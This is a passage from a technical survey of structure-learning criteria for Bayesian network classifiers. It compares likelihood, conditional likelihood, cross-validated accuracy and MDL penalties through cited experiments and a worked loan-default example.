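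A network can lose useful links to the class even when the class is not allowed to have parents. This happened in Cheng and Greiner's unrestricted networks, although they had ruled out parents by putting the class first in the order of variables. Augmented naive Bayes prevents this by requiring an arrow from the class to every attribute.

This requirement hurts accuracy when many attributes are irrelevant. Sugahara and Ueno therefore compare two marginal likelihoods for each attribute, one assuming it is independent of the class and one assuming it is not. They drop the attribute if the first is sufficiently larger. On a set of climate simulations, this removed about 13 of the 18 attributes and raised accuracy from 84.3% to 92.8%.

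With this step, their method was significantly more accurate than all the others (p < 0.05). But they chose the threshold and the equivalent sample size by cross-validated classification accuracy, so joint likelihood alone does not explain the result. They also tested each attribute separately. In Example 1, X3 and X4 predict the class only in combination, so with enough data the test would discard both.

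### Counting only the parameters that affect the class

The same research group has since changed what it optimizes. In *Learning Bayesian network classifiers by depth-first branch and bound algorithm*, Kato, Sugahara and Ueno note that ordinary structure learning also models variables that have no effect on classification. Their newer method still requires a structure that can represent the whole true distribution and in which the class has no parents. Among these structures, it picks the one with the fewest "class variable parameters", the entries in the tables that involve the class.

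Suppose default, the class, affects income and income affects savings, but default tells us nothing more about savings once we know income. Each variable has two values. If income comes before savings in the order, only the tables for default and income involve the class, and they have 1 + 2 = 3 free parameters. If savings comes first, it must have default as a parent, and income must have both default and savings. The tables involving the class then have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 free parameters, although both networks can represent the same distribution.

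The algorithm first finds the structure with the highest marginal likelihood for every order of the variables that starts with the class. It then chooses, from these structures, the one with the fewest class parameters. The method relies on a theorem that, with enough data, the first step finds a structure with the fewest possible class parameters for each order.

The second step is a shortest-path problem. Each step along the path removes one variable, and its length is the number of class parameters in that variable's table. The original search could handle only about 20 variables. Kato and colleagues speed it up by abandoning a path once its length so far, plus a minimum for the remaining variables, exceeds that of the shortest complete path already found. They calculate this minimum as if each remaining child of the class had no other parent, as in naive Bayes. On five data sets with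 31 to 58 variables, the original search never finished within six hours. The faster search found a structure for all five, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate than naive Bayes on four.

*Learning Bayesian Network Classifiers to Minimize the Class Variable Parameters* (Sugahara, Kato and Ueno, 2024) reports that its method takes less computation than an exact search by marginal likelihood. *Learning Bayesian Network Classifiers to Minimize the Number of Class Variable Parameters* (Kato, Sugahara and Ueno, 2024) describes the method as more accurate than any other Bayesian network classifier. *Learning Bayesian Network Classifiers to Minimize Class Variable Parameters* (Sugahara, Kato and colleagues, 2026) adds a search based on integer programming, a general technique for optimizing whole-number choices.

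This change addresses part of the criticism by Friedman and colleagues, because a structure is no longer favored for describing the attributes simply unless that also simplifies the prediction of the class. But the first step still uses marginal likelihood to decide which dependencies are real, including those between attributes that don't affect the prediction.

The group has also qualified its claim about consistency. In *High accuracy Bayesian network classifiers which have asymptotic consistency*, Kato, Sugahara and Ueno (2023) acknowledge that maximizing marginal likelihood does not guarantee consistency when the data do not come from a Bayesian network. They say that the newer method does.

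### Practical uses of a joint model

Even if a joint model does worse in these comparisons, it can classify cases with missing attributes and learn from records without a class. Suppose the lender knows the ages and incomes of many borrowers who are still repaying their loans, but not whether they will default. In the original naive Bayes model, a young borrower with a low income has a probability of 0.084 + 0.048 = 0.132, so the record adds log 0.132 = −2.02 to LL. It adds nothing to CLL because there is no outcome to predict.

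Only the attribute part of LL can therefore use these records, although it is just a hindrance when the lender compares structures for classification. Whether the records improve the predictions depends on how well the model describes the attributes within each class. If low income and little schooling go together for reasons unrelated to default, fitting naive Bayes may change its tables so that the class accounts for that link.

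## The case for scoring the decisions themselves

Joint and conditional likelihood both score probabilities, but a lender who only accepts or refuses each applicant just needs to know which class is more probable. If the aim is correct decisions, even conditional likelihood is a proxy. The direct measure is 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The error is the average of this loss over new cases.

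*Learning Bayesian network classifiers by risk minimization* (Kelner and Lerner, 2012) illustrates the difference with two cases. Classifier A gives the true classes probabilities of 0.30 and 0.51, while classifier B gives them 0.45 and 0.49. CLL is −1.88 for A and −1.51 for B, so choosing by CLL selects B, although B gets both cases wrong and A gets one right. More data doesn't always remove the conflict. In the double-counted evidence example, choosing by CLL gave the worse classifier even with the true population probabilities.

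### Large errors that change no decision

Domingos and Pazzani state exactly when naive Bayes makes the best decision in a two-class problem. Let p be the true probability of class 1 given the attributes, and let r and s be the products that naive Bayes computes for class 1 and class 0. The decision is the best possible if

(p ≥ 1/2 and r ≥ s) or (p ≤ 1/2 and r ≤ s)

Suppose there are two classes. If the true probability of one is 0.51 and naive Bayes estimates 0.99, it still chooses the more probable class. If the true probability is 0.49 and the estimate is 0.51, it chooses the less probable class, although the estimate is off by only 0.02.

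Domingos and Pazzani use this condition to prove that naive Bayes can learn some rules perfectly even though the attributes are dependent. Suppose the lender approves an application only if it meets all of n conditions, and every combination of met and unmet conditions is equally common. Only one of the 2^n combinations leads to approval, so P(approved) = 1/2^n. Every approved application meets every condition. Of the 2^n − 1 combinations that lead to refusal, 2^(n−1) − 1 meet any given condition, so

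q = P(condition met | refused) = (2^(n−1) − 1) / (2^n − 1)

which is slightly less than 1/2.

If an application fails a condition, the product for approval contains a zero and naive Bayes correctly refuses it. If it meets them all, the two products are

approved: 1/2^n

refused: [(2^n − 1) / 2^n] × q^n

The second is smaller than q^n, which is smaller than 1/2^n, so naive Bayes correctly approves. It therefore makes no errors for any n.

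The probabilities from naive Bayes are nevertheless poor. The conditions are dependent among refused applications. With two conditions, for example, a refused application that meets the first must fail the second. For an application that meets every condition, the true probability of approval is 1, but naive Bayes gives 0.75 with two conditions, 0.645 with three and 0.503 with ten. The estimate falls toward one half but stays above it. Domingos and Pazzani note that the result can fail if the approved combination is rarer than 1 in 2^n for n conditions, and is more robust to sampling error if the combination is more common.

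Naive Bayes does not learn every simple rule. For example, if the class is true only when at least 8 of 25 attributes are present, it also predicts "true" for cases with 6 or 7. Domingos and Pazzani correct this by adding a constant to the score of one class, choosing the constant that gives the highest accuracy on the training data. This moves the decision threshold but leaves the probability tables unchanged. In preliminary tests on such rules with fewer than 18 attributes, the corrected classifier made no errors when trained on all possible cases. On the mushroom data, the same correction raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2%.

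Domingos and Pazzani also compared naive Bayes with C4.5 on 28 data sets, many of them with strong dependence between attributes. Naive Bayes was more accurate on 19 and less accurate on 9. The average strength of the dependence explained only 4% of the variation in the difference in accuracy between the two methods.

### Bias, variance and the decision boundary

A learner's estimates also change from one training sample to another. Jerome Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, examines how this variation affects decisions. (He is not the Friedman who introduced TAN.) Take one combination of attribute values, and let f be the true probability of class 1 and f̂ the estimate. Over many training samples, f̂ has a mean m and a standard deviation σ. Its average squared error is

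(f − m)² + σ²

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. They simply add up, so reducing either one always helps.

The error rate of the decisions is

min(f, 1 − f) + |2f − 1| × P(f̂ is on the wrong side of 1/2)

The first term is the error that even the best classifier makes. If f̂ roughly follows a normal distribution, the probability in the second term is Φ(b/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and b is what Jerome Friedman calls the boundary bias:

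b = m − 1/2 if f is below 1/2, and 1/2 − m if f is above it

The boundary bias is negative when the average estimate is on the correct side of one half. The formula does not include the distance between the average estimate and the true probability.

Suppose a borrower's true probability of repaying is 0.8, so the lowest possible error rate is 20%. The table compares four ways of estimating that probability.

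| Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Squared error | Chance of being on the wrong side | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 6.7% | 24.0% |
| 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.063 | 0.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.163 | 59.9% | 55.9% |
| 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.123 | 99.4% | 79.6% |

The second method has a large bias and a higher squared error than the first, but its decisions are nearly optimal. In the last two rows, the average estimate is on the wrong side of the decision threshold, so a lower variance makes the decisions worse by putting more of the estimates on that side.

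A method that pulls its estimates toward the overall share of class 1 therefore does little harm when the classes are equally common. Such a method replaces f by

(1 − α) × f + α × (share of class 1)

for some α between 0 and 1. If the share is 0.5, the result stays on the same side of one half as f. The lender's default rate is 20%, however. With α = 0.6, a true default probability of 0.8 becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the lender accepts a borrower who will probably default.

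Jerome Friedman showed both effects in simulations with nearest-neighbor classifiers, which estimate a class probability from the most similar training records. The data had 20 attributes, but the class depended only on whether the first exceeded one half. With 12,800 records and equally common classes, averaging over 17 neighbors gave the lowest squared error, while averaging over 7,953 gave the lowest classification error, 1.3%. When one class was three times as common as the other, the lowest classification error was 10.5%. Subtracting 0.25 from every estimate before deciding reduced that error to 1.6%. The subtraction shifts the decision boundary without improving the probabilities, as does the constant that Domingos and Pazzani added.

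Jerome Friedman argues that naive Bayes also succeeds because its probabilities, though too smooth, usually fall on the correct side of the decision boundary. The approval rule fits this account, since naive Bayes pulls a true probability of 1 toward one half. But double counting pushes estimates toward 0 or 1, so excessive smoothing is only part of the explanation. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* finds significant shortcomings in all earlier decompositions for 0/1 loss, including Friedman's. However, the point that only the side of the boundary matters does not depend on the normal approximation.

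### Trying each change and measuring its accuracy

These results suggest choosing a structure by trying a change, measuring how many held-out cases the new classifier gets right, and keeping the change if accuracy improves. A search that runs the whole classifier to score each candidate is called a wrapper. *Augmented semi naive bayes classifier* (2024) describes an early example, Pazzani's algorithm for naive Bayes. At each step, the algorithm either removes an attribute or merges two groups of attributes, whichever most improves cross-validated accuracy, and it stops when neither helps.

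In their merging experiment on ten real data sets, Domingos and Pazzani also tried choosing the pair to merge by cross-validated accuracy instead of dependence. The resulting classifier was significantly better on three data sets and significantly worse on none. On a data set of glass samples, for example, test accuracy was 48.9% with the pair chosen by accuracy and 42.6% with the most dependent pair.

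They then allowed repeated merging. On the mushroom data, the accuracy criterion reached 99.3%, against 94.0% for dependence, even though they gave the dependence method an advantage by choosing its stopping point using the test data. When they tried every pair on four of the data sets, cross-validated accuracy explained between 24% and 91% of the variation in test accuracy, far more than dependence did.

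Keogh and Pazzani applied the same idea to TAN in 1999. Their search starts with naive Bayes, tries each arrow that TAN allows between attributes, and adds the one that most improves cross-validated accuracy. It repeats this until no arrow helps. Unlike the usual TAN algorithm, it can stop before building a complete tree.

With 36 attributes, the first step has to test 630 pairs, so Keogh and Pazzani also proposed a shortcut. It tries each attribute as the parent of every other attribute that doesn't have a parent yet, and picks the "super-parent", the attribute that gives the highest accuracy. It then looks for the best child of that attribute. This takes 36 tests and then 35, or 71 in all, but it can miss a good arrow from an attribute that is a poor parent for most of the others.

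Pernkopf and Bilmes also used accuracy to choose structures in their 2005 comparison. According to Kelner and Lerner, this produced the most accurate classifiers on almost half of the 25 data sets.

### Kelner and Lerner's comparison with likelihood scores

Kelner and Lerner extend the wrapper to unrestricted networks. Their score, risk minimization by cross-validation (RMCV), is a structure's cross-validated error on the N training records when the learner fills in the tables by counting:

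RMCV = (number of wrong predictions on the left-out parts) / N

The learner looks for the structure with the lowest score by hill-climbing, then fills in the final tables from all the training records.

Kelner and Lerner first tested RMCV on problems with five variables, small enough to score every possible structure. On two small real data sets, Iris and Balance, many structures with good MDL scores were poor classifiers. Without a penalty, CLL on the training data kept rising after test accuracy had begun to fall. RMCV predicted test accuracy much better than training accuracy did. It was typically off by about 4 percentage points on Iris and 3 on Balance, while training accuracy was off by about 16 and 39.

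The third problem was artificial, with 5,000 training and 5,000 test records. Of the 29,281 structures, 3,766 shared the highest test accuracy of 82.6%, and RMCV ranked exactly these structures first. MDL and marginal likelihood each ranked a single structure first, and CLL ranked 158 first, all of them among the 3,766. A learner selects only one structure, so every score would have led to a classifier with the highest test accuracy.

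The main experiment used 22 public data sets, with ten random five-fold splits of each. The researchers divided each training set into four parts to compute RMCV and kept the test records out of the search. The table shows average accuracy in percent for each score and starting structure. K2 is a form of marginal likelihood that gives equal weight to all parameter values. The two CLL methods are those of Grossman and Domingos.

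| Score | Search starting from naive Bayes | Search starting with no arrows |
|---|---|---|
| RMCV | 84.78 | 81.72 |
| MDL | 81.55 | 80.91 |
| Marginal likelihood (K2) | 80.99 | 80.91 |
| CLL with MDL penalty | not tested | 81.41 |
| CLL, at most two parents | not tested | 76.76 |

When the search starts from naive Bayes, the comparison with the joint scores is strong evidence for RMCV because the starting point and search method are the same. RMCV was more accurate than MDL on 15 data sets and less than one percentage point behind on the other seven. Almost a third of its average lead came from tic-tac-toe, where RMCV reached 90.0% and MDL 68.2%.

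The evidence against CLL is weaker. Kelner and Lerner compare RMCV starting from naive Bayes with CLL starting from no arrows, which gives RMCV the better starting point. Even with that advantage, the difference between RMCV and penalized CLL was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.098) in their test of all the Bayesian network classifiers. When both searches start with no arrows, RMCV leads by only 0.3 points on average and is more accurate on 13 data sets, less accurate on eight and tied on one. Most of its lead over penalized CLL may therefore come from the starting point.

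TAN averaged 82.51% and naive Bayes 81.35%, both significantly worse than RMCV from naive Bayes. RMCV did not differ significantly from linear support vector machines, decision trees or neural networks.

### Flat stretches, ties and lucky structures

Accuracy changes only when a prediction changes, so a search guided by accuracy can stop before it has added every useful arrow. This seems to have happened on Mofn, an artificial problem in which the class is true if at least three of seven relevant attributes are present. If each attribute is equally likely to be present or absent, 77% of cases are true. Knowing that one relevant attribute is present raises that probability to 89%, and knowing that it is absent lowers it to 66%. Adding an arrow between the class and this attribute therefore raises CLL, but the prediction is "true" either way, so accuracy stays the same.

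When the search started with no arrows, RMCV and three related scores all had 77.98% accuracy on Mofn, which suggests that none of them led to a useful arrow. MDL reached 93.75% from the same start. Starting from naive Bayes largely avoids the problem, because combinations of attributes can already change the prediction. RMCV reached 94.77% from that start.

The score does not distinguish among the 3,766 tied structures, so the learned arrows may describe the data poorly even if the decisions are good. Kelner and Lerner leave open whether all the relationships in a network learned this way are justified. A learner could break ties using CLL or the number of parameters.

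Repeated selection can also overfit the validation records. Suppose 100 structures are all 80% accurate and the lender tests each on 100 records. If their errors were independent, the best one would appear to be about 89% accurate by luck. Similar structures make many of the same errors, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of structures tested, and a search can test thousands. Cross-validation does not solve this when the search reuses the same parts. An unbiased estimate of accuracy requires test records that the search never used, as in Kelner and Lerner's experiment.

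The way the search uses validation records affects the classifier's accuracy. Kelner and Lerner compared RMCV with a version that needs less computation because it tests each structure on only a quarter of the training records. Average accuracy was 82.7% when the search drew a new quarter at each step, 83.3% when it kept the same quarter, and 84.8% when it used all four in turn. With a new quarter at each step, a structure can look better just because it was tested on easier records.

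On the artificial five-variable problem, RMCV estimated an accuracy of 83.4% for the tied structures, but their accuracy on the test data was 82.6%. Kelner and Lerner treat this as mild overfitting, but with 5,000 records in each set, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Finally, the search is slow, like a search by CLL. On the chess data, the first version of the program took about 63 days. Kelner and Lerner reduced this to 11 hours by recalculating only the tables that changed and skipping changes that could not affect the class prediction. TAN took 2.5 seconds. On 20,000 images of letters with 26 classes, even the faster version took more than 18 days.

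One can also score the class probabilities by squared error. Kelner and Lerner report that Guo and Greiner found classification error to be one of the best criteria in tests on mainly artificial data, but recommended expected squared error, which did better. Kelner and Lerner object that these tests compared the true network with modified versions of it, and did not use classification error to guide a full search on real data.

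### When the probabilities matter after all

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal. Suppose accepting a borrower who defaults costs the lender four times as much as refusing one who would have repaid. Jerome Friedman gives the general rule for such cases, which here is to refuse when

P(default) ≥ cost of refusing a good borrower / (sum of the two costs)

The threshold for refusal is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The old borrower with a low income had a default probability of 0.333, so the lender now refuses the loan instead of approving it. A different threshold can also cause naive Bayes to make errors on the ten-condition approval rule, where it previously made none. It gives qualifying applications a probability of 0.503, so it would reject all of them if the approval threshold were 0.6.

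If the costs are known in advance, the learner can count the cost of each mistake in place of the number of mistakes. Kelner and Lerner suggest this as a future extension of RMCV. If the costs are unknown or vary from loan to loan, CLL is the better target, because log-loss combines the costs of decisions at every threshold. To see this, scale the two costs so that they add up to 1. With a threshold of t, refusing a good borrower costs t and accepting a defaulter costs 1 − t. If the model gives a defaulter a default probability of q, the lender mistakenly accepts that borrower at every threshold above q. Giving each threshold a weight of 1/[t(1 − t)] and adding up the costs yields

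∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) / [t(1 − t)] dt = ∫ from q to 1 of (1/t) dt = −log q

This is exactly the log-loss for that borrower, and the same calculation works for borrowers who repay. By contrast, 0/1 loss uses only the threshold of one half. The weights are largest for thresholds near 0 and 1, so CLL is still an imperfect target for a lender who knows that the threshold will always be 0.2.

Probabilities also matter when someone else makes the final decision. A loan officer may know that an applicant has just found a better job, and can combine that with the model's odds. If the model gives nearly even odds when the outcome is almost certain, weak new evidence can overturn a correct prediction.

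A lender who can fund only the safest 100 applicants needs a good ranking, but not necessarily accurate probabilities. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. Ling and Zhang adapted Keogh and Pazzani's shortcut to choose arrows by AUC, and according to Kelner and Lerner, the resulting classifiers also had high accuracy. Choosing by accuracy did not noticeably harm the ranking either. On the 14 two-class data sets, RMCV had an average AUC of 0.909, while the other Bayesian network classifiers averaged between 0.866 and 0.891. Most of these differences were not significant.

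## Whether complexity penalties correct the fault or add to it

Scores for choosing a structure combine a measure of fit, such as LL or CLL, with a restraint on complexity, such as a penalty or a limit on the number of parents. Most of the dispute has been about the measure of fit, but Friedman and colleagues blamed the penalty when the networks for soybean-large ignored 30 of its 35 attributes. If they were right, replacing LL with CLL and keeping the penalty would leave much of the fault uncorrected.

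This section uses base-2 logarithms unless stated otherwise, so scores and penalties are in bits.

### What the penalties guard against

The MDL penalty guards against overfitting, but it is the same for every parameter in the network. The lender's chain, age → income → default, has five free parameters, and BIC subtracts half of log N for each, although only the two in the table for default affect the prediction.

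According to *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), BIC comes from a large-sample approximation to the probability of each model given the data, not from an evaluation of the error. That makes it a reasonable tool for finding the true graph. *Learning the Finer Things* (2023) cites a 2002 test by Yang and Chang in which MDL was the best of five scores at identifying the true structure from a set of candidates.

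Marginal likelihood has no explicit penalty, but it restrains complexity through its successive predictions of whole records. A complex structure has more table rows to learn, so its early predictions are poor, and they stay in the total. Kontkanen and colleagues split each of these predictions into two factors:

P(attributes, class | earlier records) = P(class | attributes, earlier records) × P(attributes | earlier records)

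Suppose the lender's network has one arrow, from default to income, and all parameter values are equally plausible at the start. Three records arrive.

| Record | Probability of the whole record | Probability of the class given income | Probability of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| repaid, high income | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| default, low income | 1/6 | 3/7 | 7/18 |
| repaid, high income | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
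| Product | 1/72 | 1/7 | 7/72 |

The marginal likelihood is 1/72, but only the factor of 1/7 concerns default. A structure that quickly learns which incomes are common gains as much as one that quickly learns who defaults. The complexity penalty works the same way, since slow learning about the attributes lowers the marginal likelihood as much as slow learning about the class.

### The price of linking an attribute to the class

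Suppose the class has k values and an attribute has r. Adding an arrow from the class to the attribute gives the attribute's table k rows for every row it had before. With q rows before, the penalty rises by

(log N / 2) × (k − 1) × (r − 1) × q

Soybean-large has 19 classes and 562 records, of which about 450 are available for training in five-fold cross-validation. The penalty for each parameter is half of log₂ 450, or 4.41 bits. A two-valued attribute has one free parameter if it has no parents and 19 if the class is its parent, so adding an arrow from the class to the attribute increases the penalty by 18 × 4.41, or about 79 bits. The arrow also raises the log likelihood by N times the mutual information between the attribute and the class. It therefore improves the score only if that mutual information is more than 79/450, or about 0.18 bits per case.

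| Classes | Two-valued parents the attribute already has | Extra parameters | Penalty (bits) | Information needed per case (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 1 | 4.4 | 0.01 |
| 19 | none | 18 | 79 | 0.18 |
| 19 | one | 36 | 159 | 0.35 |
| 19 | two | 72 | 317 | 0.71 |
| 19 | three | 144 | 635 | 1.41 |

A two-valued attribute can carry at most 1 bit, so once it has three other attributes as parents, no evidence could justify adding the class as another parent. A first link between two such attributes adds only one parameter. The penalty is therefore 18 times smaller for links among attributes than for links to the class, and each link among attributes increases the penalty for a later link to the class.

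Each link is scored separately, so many useful attributes can be left out at once. Suppose 30 two-valued attributes each carry 0.1 bits about the class and are independent given the class. Together they could carry up to 3 of the 4.25 bits needed to identify one of 19 equally common classes. But each link falls short of the 0.18 bits needed to include it, so the network with the best MDL score would use none of them.

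The same thing can happen with two classes. Suppose each of 35 attributes matches the class 55% of the time, independently of the others given the class. Each carries 0.007 bits of information about the class, below the threshold of 0.01. Naive Bayes with the true probabilities would be right about 72% of the time, while a network without the links between the class and the attributes would be right half the time. In a real sample of 450 records, chance would lift roughly a third of the attributes above the threshold.

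Marginal likelihood usually imposes a smaller penalty than BIC in such cases. BIC's penalty uses the logarithm of the whole sample size, although each class in soybean-large has only about 24 training records on average. With a uniform prior over parameter values, the marginal likelihood penalty for a row with 24 records is about 2 to 3 bits, compared with 4.4 under BIC. The total penalty for the link is then roughly 34 to 50 bits instead of 79, unless the attribute hardly varies within a class.

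In a 1999 experiment, Kontkanen and colleagues isolated the effect of the complexity penalty by scoring every structure obtained by removing arrows from naive Bayes. Among these structures, LL alone would always keep every arrow and choose naive Bayes, so any loss compared with naive Bayes must come from the penalty.

With at most 250 training records from each of 18 data sets, choosing by MDL made the error 11.4% higher than that of naive Bayes in relative terms, and the class log-loss 61.1% higher. Choosing by marginal likelihood made the error only slightly higher. Some pruning would have helped, since the best structure in hindsight had an error 7.6% lower than that of naive Bayes, but MDL removed arrows that mattered.

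### Objective and penalty compared

Grossman and Domingos ran searches with both measures of fit and restrained complexity in two ways, with a limit of two parents per variable and with the MDL penalty. The table gives the unweighted mean error over all 25 data sets and the error on soybean-large.

| Measure of fit | Mean error, two parents | Mean error, MDL penalty | Soybean-large, two parents | Soybean-large, MDL penalty |
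|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLL | 15.9% | 23.1% | 7.5% | 33.7% |
| LL | 17.1% | 23.0% | 9.2% | 36.7% |

Both searches with the parent limit had a lower mean error than naive Bayes (18.1%), and both with the penalty had a higher one. Changing the measure of fit from LL to CLL lowered the mean error by 1.2 points under the parent limit but did not lower it under the penalty. Replacing the parent limit with the penalty raised the mean error by 6 to 7 points. On soybean-large, the penalty roughly quadrupled the error with either measure of fit.

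With CLL, the parent limit gave lower error than the MDL penalty on 20 data sets and higher error on five. With LL, it gave lower error on 16 and higher error on eight, with one tie. The pattern therefore does not depend only on a few large losses. Grossman and Domingos conclude that the MDL penalty is not well suited to training Bayesian network classifiers.

Small samples do not fully explain the higher error either. On the letter data set, which has 15,000 training records, the penalty raised the error from 18.3% to 35.3% with CLL and from 19.0% to 30.0% with LL.

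The penalty for adding a link does not easily explain some of the results, however. Heart has two classes and about 216 training records, so the penalty for linking the class to a two-valued attribute is 3.9 bits, or 0.018 bits per case. Naive Bayes had an error of only 15.5% on this data set, so some attributes should easily outweigh that penalty. But the penalized searches had errors of 46.4% and 43.9%. Their log-loss, in natural logarithms, was 0.705 and 0.716 per case, worse than the 0.693 from giving both classes a probability of one half. On glass2, which also has two classes, both searches had a log-loss of 0.726. Something in the search or the program may have contributed to these results. Without these two data sets, the penalty still adds 5.8 points to the mean error with CLL and 4.4 with LL, while using LL instead of CLL under the parent limit adds 1.3.

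The averages also give a data set of 80 records the same weight as one of 20,000. Two of the 25 data sets, diabetes and pima, have the same size and the same error for nine of the ten methods, so they are probably the same data under two names. The greedy search can miss attributes that are useful only in combination. The comparison is between two restraints, so it does not show what would happen without any restraint.

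Other experiments with the penalty had mixed results. In Sugahara and Ueno's tests, CLL with the penalty was again less accurate than CLL with at most two parents, by 2.2 points, but in Kelner and Lerner's it was 4.7 points more accurate. Madden's MDL networks, with smoothed tables, usually outperformed naive Bayes. The penalty can greatly reduce accuracy, but how often it does depends on details that these studies did not vary one at a time.

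In Grossman and Domingos's experiment, an unrestricted search by marginal likelihood did no better than MDL. Its mean error was 24.1%, and its error on soybean-large was 64.7%. The score also included a prior that gave lower probability to structures whose arrows differed more from those of the starting network, so this result does not isolate the effect of marginal likelihood.

### Why conditional MDL keeps the problem

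Friedman and colleagues had suggested a conditional MDL score in 1997, without testing it. It replaces LL with CLL and leaves the length of the network description unchanged:

conditional MDL = (log N / 2) × F − CLL

The penalized CLL search used this score, where F is still the number of free parameters in the whole network and lower is better.

Part of F has nothing to do with the class. In the lender's chain, the arrow from age to income adds a parameter but can't change CLL, so the search leaves it out, which doesn't affect the predictions. A penalty on parameters inside the Markov blanket can matter more. When the lender adds an arrow from age to income in naive Bayes, the income table gains two parameters, one for each class. Conditional MDL penalizes both, but the odds of default gain only one adjustable number, because the prediction depends on how the classes differ.

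The larger problem is that the penalty can grow without limit, while the possible gain in CLL is bounded. In the joint score, each attribute linked to the class increases LL, and in naive Bayes these gains add up. CLL, however, cannot exceed zero. For 450 records and 19 equally common classes, a model that uses no attributes has a CLL of −1,912 bits, so adding attributes can raise it by at most 1,912 bits.

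Linking the class to 35 two-valued attributes adds 2,776 bits to the MDL penalty. Naive Bayes would therefore have a worse conditional MDL score than a network with no arrows, even if it predicted every class with certainty. At most 24 such links could improve the fit enough to offset their penalty. This may help explain why Grossman and Domingos found no improvement in mean error when they replaced LL with CLL but kept the penalty.

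### Averaging over the parameters while scoring only the class

If a fixed price per parameter is the difficulty, marginal likelihood suggests another approach: average over the parameters, but score only the class predictions. The supervised marginal likelihood is the probability of all the classes in the data given all the attributes:

P(all classes | all attributes) = P(all classes, all attributes) / P(all attributes)

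The numerator is the ordinary marginal likelihood and has a simple formula. The denominator sums over every possible assignment of classes to the records. For the lender's 100 loans, that is 2^100, or about 10^30, assignments.

Kontkanen and colleagues first approximated the average with a single set of parameters, fitted to the attributes and classes together. This did no better than the ordinary marginal likelihood. They attribute the result to the approximation, which effectively reduces the score to log-loss on the training data and so no longer restrains complexity.

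A more practical score multiplies only the class factors from the record-by-record predictions, which gives 1/7 in the lender's example. The model predicts each record's class from its attributes and all earlier complete records, then learns from that record. Heckerman and Meek compare this score with the supervised marginal likelihood, which in effect uses the attributes of all the records, including later ones, to predict each class. The two scores agree if the attributes alone carry no information about the parameters that determine the class. In naive Bayes they usually do, and the two scores differed in every small example that Heckerman and Meek tried.

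Unlike the ordinary marginal likelihood, the sequential class score depends on the order of the records, so Kontkanen and colleagues also averaged it over ten random orders. The averaged score chose the best classifiers in their experiment, by both error and log-loss. Cross-validation also did well. They explain this by showing that leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each record from all the others, approximates the supervised marginal likelihood. The approximation uses the actual classes of later records instead of averaging over them as unknowns.

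These scores still restrain complexity, because a table with too many rows for the data gives poor class predictions while its rows are nearly empty. But they do not penalize a parameter that has no effect on the class. The experiment supports this idea only for naive Bayes with some arrows removed, where there are no dependencies between attributes to choose.

For networks in which the class has parents but no children, the supervised marginal likelihood has an exact formula that is easy to compute. Kontkanen and colleagues used it in 2001 to score small groups of attributes as parents of the class. They tried two ways of using the groups on 15 data sets:

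- Averaging the predictions of many small networks, each with a few parents for the class, clearly improved log-loss compared with naive Bayes except when each network had only one parent. It did not reduce the average error.
- Adding arrows to naive Bayes between all the attributes in the same group lowered the average error as well as the log-loss.

The supervised score thus helped to choose dependencies, although the final classifier in the second method still used tables from ordinary generative learning.

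### Guo and Greiner's comparison of selection criteria

Guo and Greiner (2005), in *Discriminative Model Selection for Belief Net Structures*, compared several criteria without a full search. They drew small samples from a known network and made a series of candidate structures by removing or adding arrows in that network's Markov blanket of the class. Each criterion picked one candidate, and its score was that candidate's error on 1,000 new records divided by the error of the best candidate, so a perfect criterion would score 1.

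They tested five main criteria. Two were joint scores, BIC and a form of marginal likelihood called BDe. The other three concerned the class:

- Conditional BIC uses CLL and charges only for parameters in the Markov blanket, which removes most of the irrelevant parameters from the penalty.
- Training error is the share of training records that the model misclassifies.
- "Bias squared plus variance" adds the squared error of the class probabilities to an estimate of their variance.

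Write p for the probability the model gives to a record's actual class, and t for the share of training records with the same attributes that belong to that class. The last criterion is then the average over the records of

(t − p)² + estimated variance of p

The variance term measures the uncertainty in the class probability that comes from uncertainty in the table entries. An extra parameter therefore raises the term only if it makes the class probability less certain. BIC instead adds the same penalty for every parameter.

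One test used ALARM, a published network for a monitoring system, with 50 training records. In one example, the most accurate candidate had two more arrows than the true network. The candidate chosen by bias squared plus variance had one more arrow than the true network, BIC's had seven fewer, and conditional BIC's had nine fewer. BDe selected the true network itself. Bias squared plus variance did well for all three choices of class variable, and BDe was very close.

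Guo and Greiner also generated 180 networks with seven variables, in six groups of increasing complexity, and drew samples of 20 records. BIC and conditional BIC did well only when the true network was very simple, because they almost always picked the simplest candidate, whatever the data. This is unsurprising, since CLL can gain at most 20 bits with 20 records and two classes. The penalty is 2.2 bits per parameter, so that gain could offset the penalty for at most nine extra parameters.

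In this experiment, the strength of the penalty mattered more than whether the score was joint or conditional. Selecting models by BDe worked well, although BDe gives the class no special role. Conditional BIC led to poor choices despite measuring the right kind of fit and ignoring most irrelevant parameters.

When Guo and Greiner used cross-validation, fitting the tables on four-fifths of the records and scoring them on the rest, bias squared plus variance was often the best criterion, closely followed by classification error. Cross-validation improved the choices made with bias squared plus variance when the true network was simple, but made them somewhat worse when it was complex, because it left fewer records for fitting the tables. BIC and conditional BIC still nearly always picked the simplest structure. Guo and Greiner recommend cross-validation on balance, and fitting the tables by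 joint likelihood instead of CLL.

*Appendix to Discriminative Model Selection for Belief Net Structures* (2005) extends the tests to samples of 10 to 200 records and networks of 15 variables. The samples are still small, and Kelner and Lerner's objection that the earlier tests involved no full search applies to these tests too.

### A criterion in which the penalties cancel

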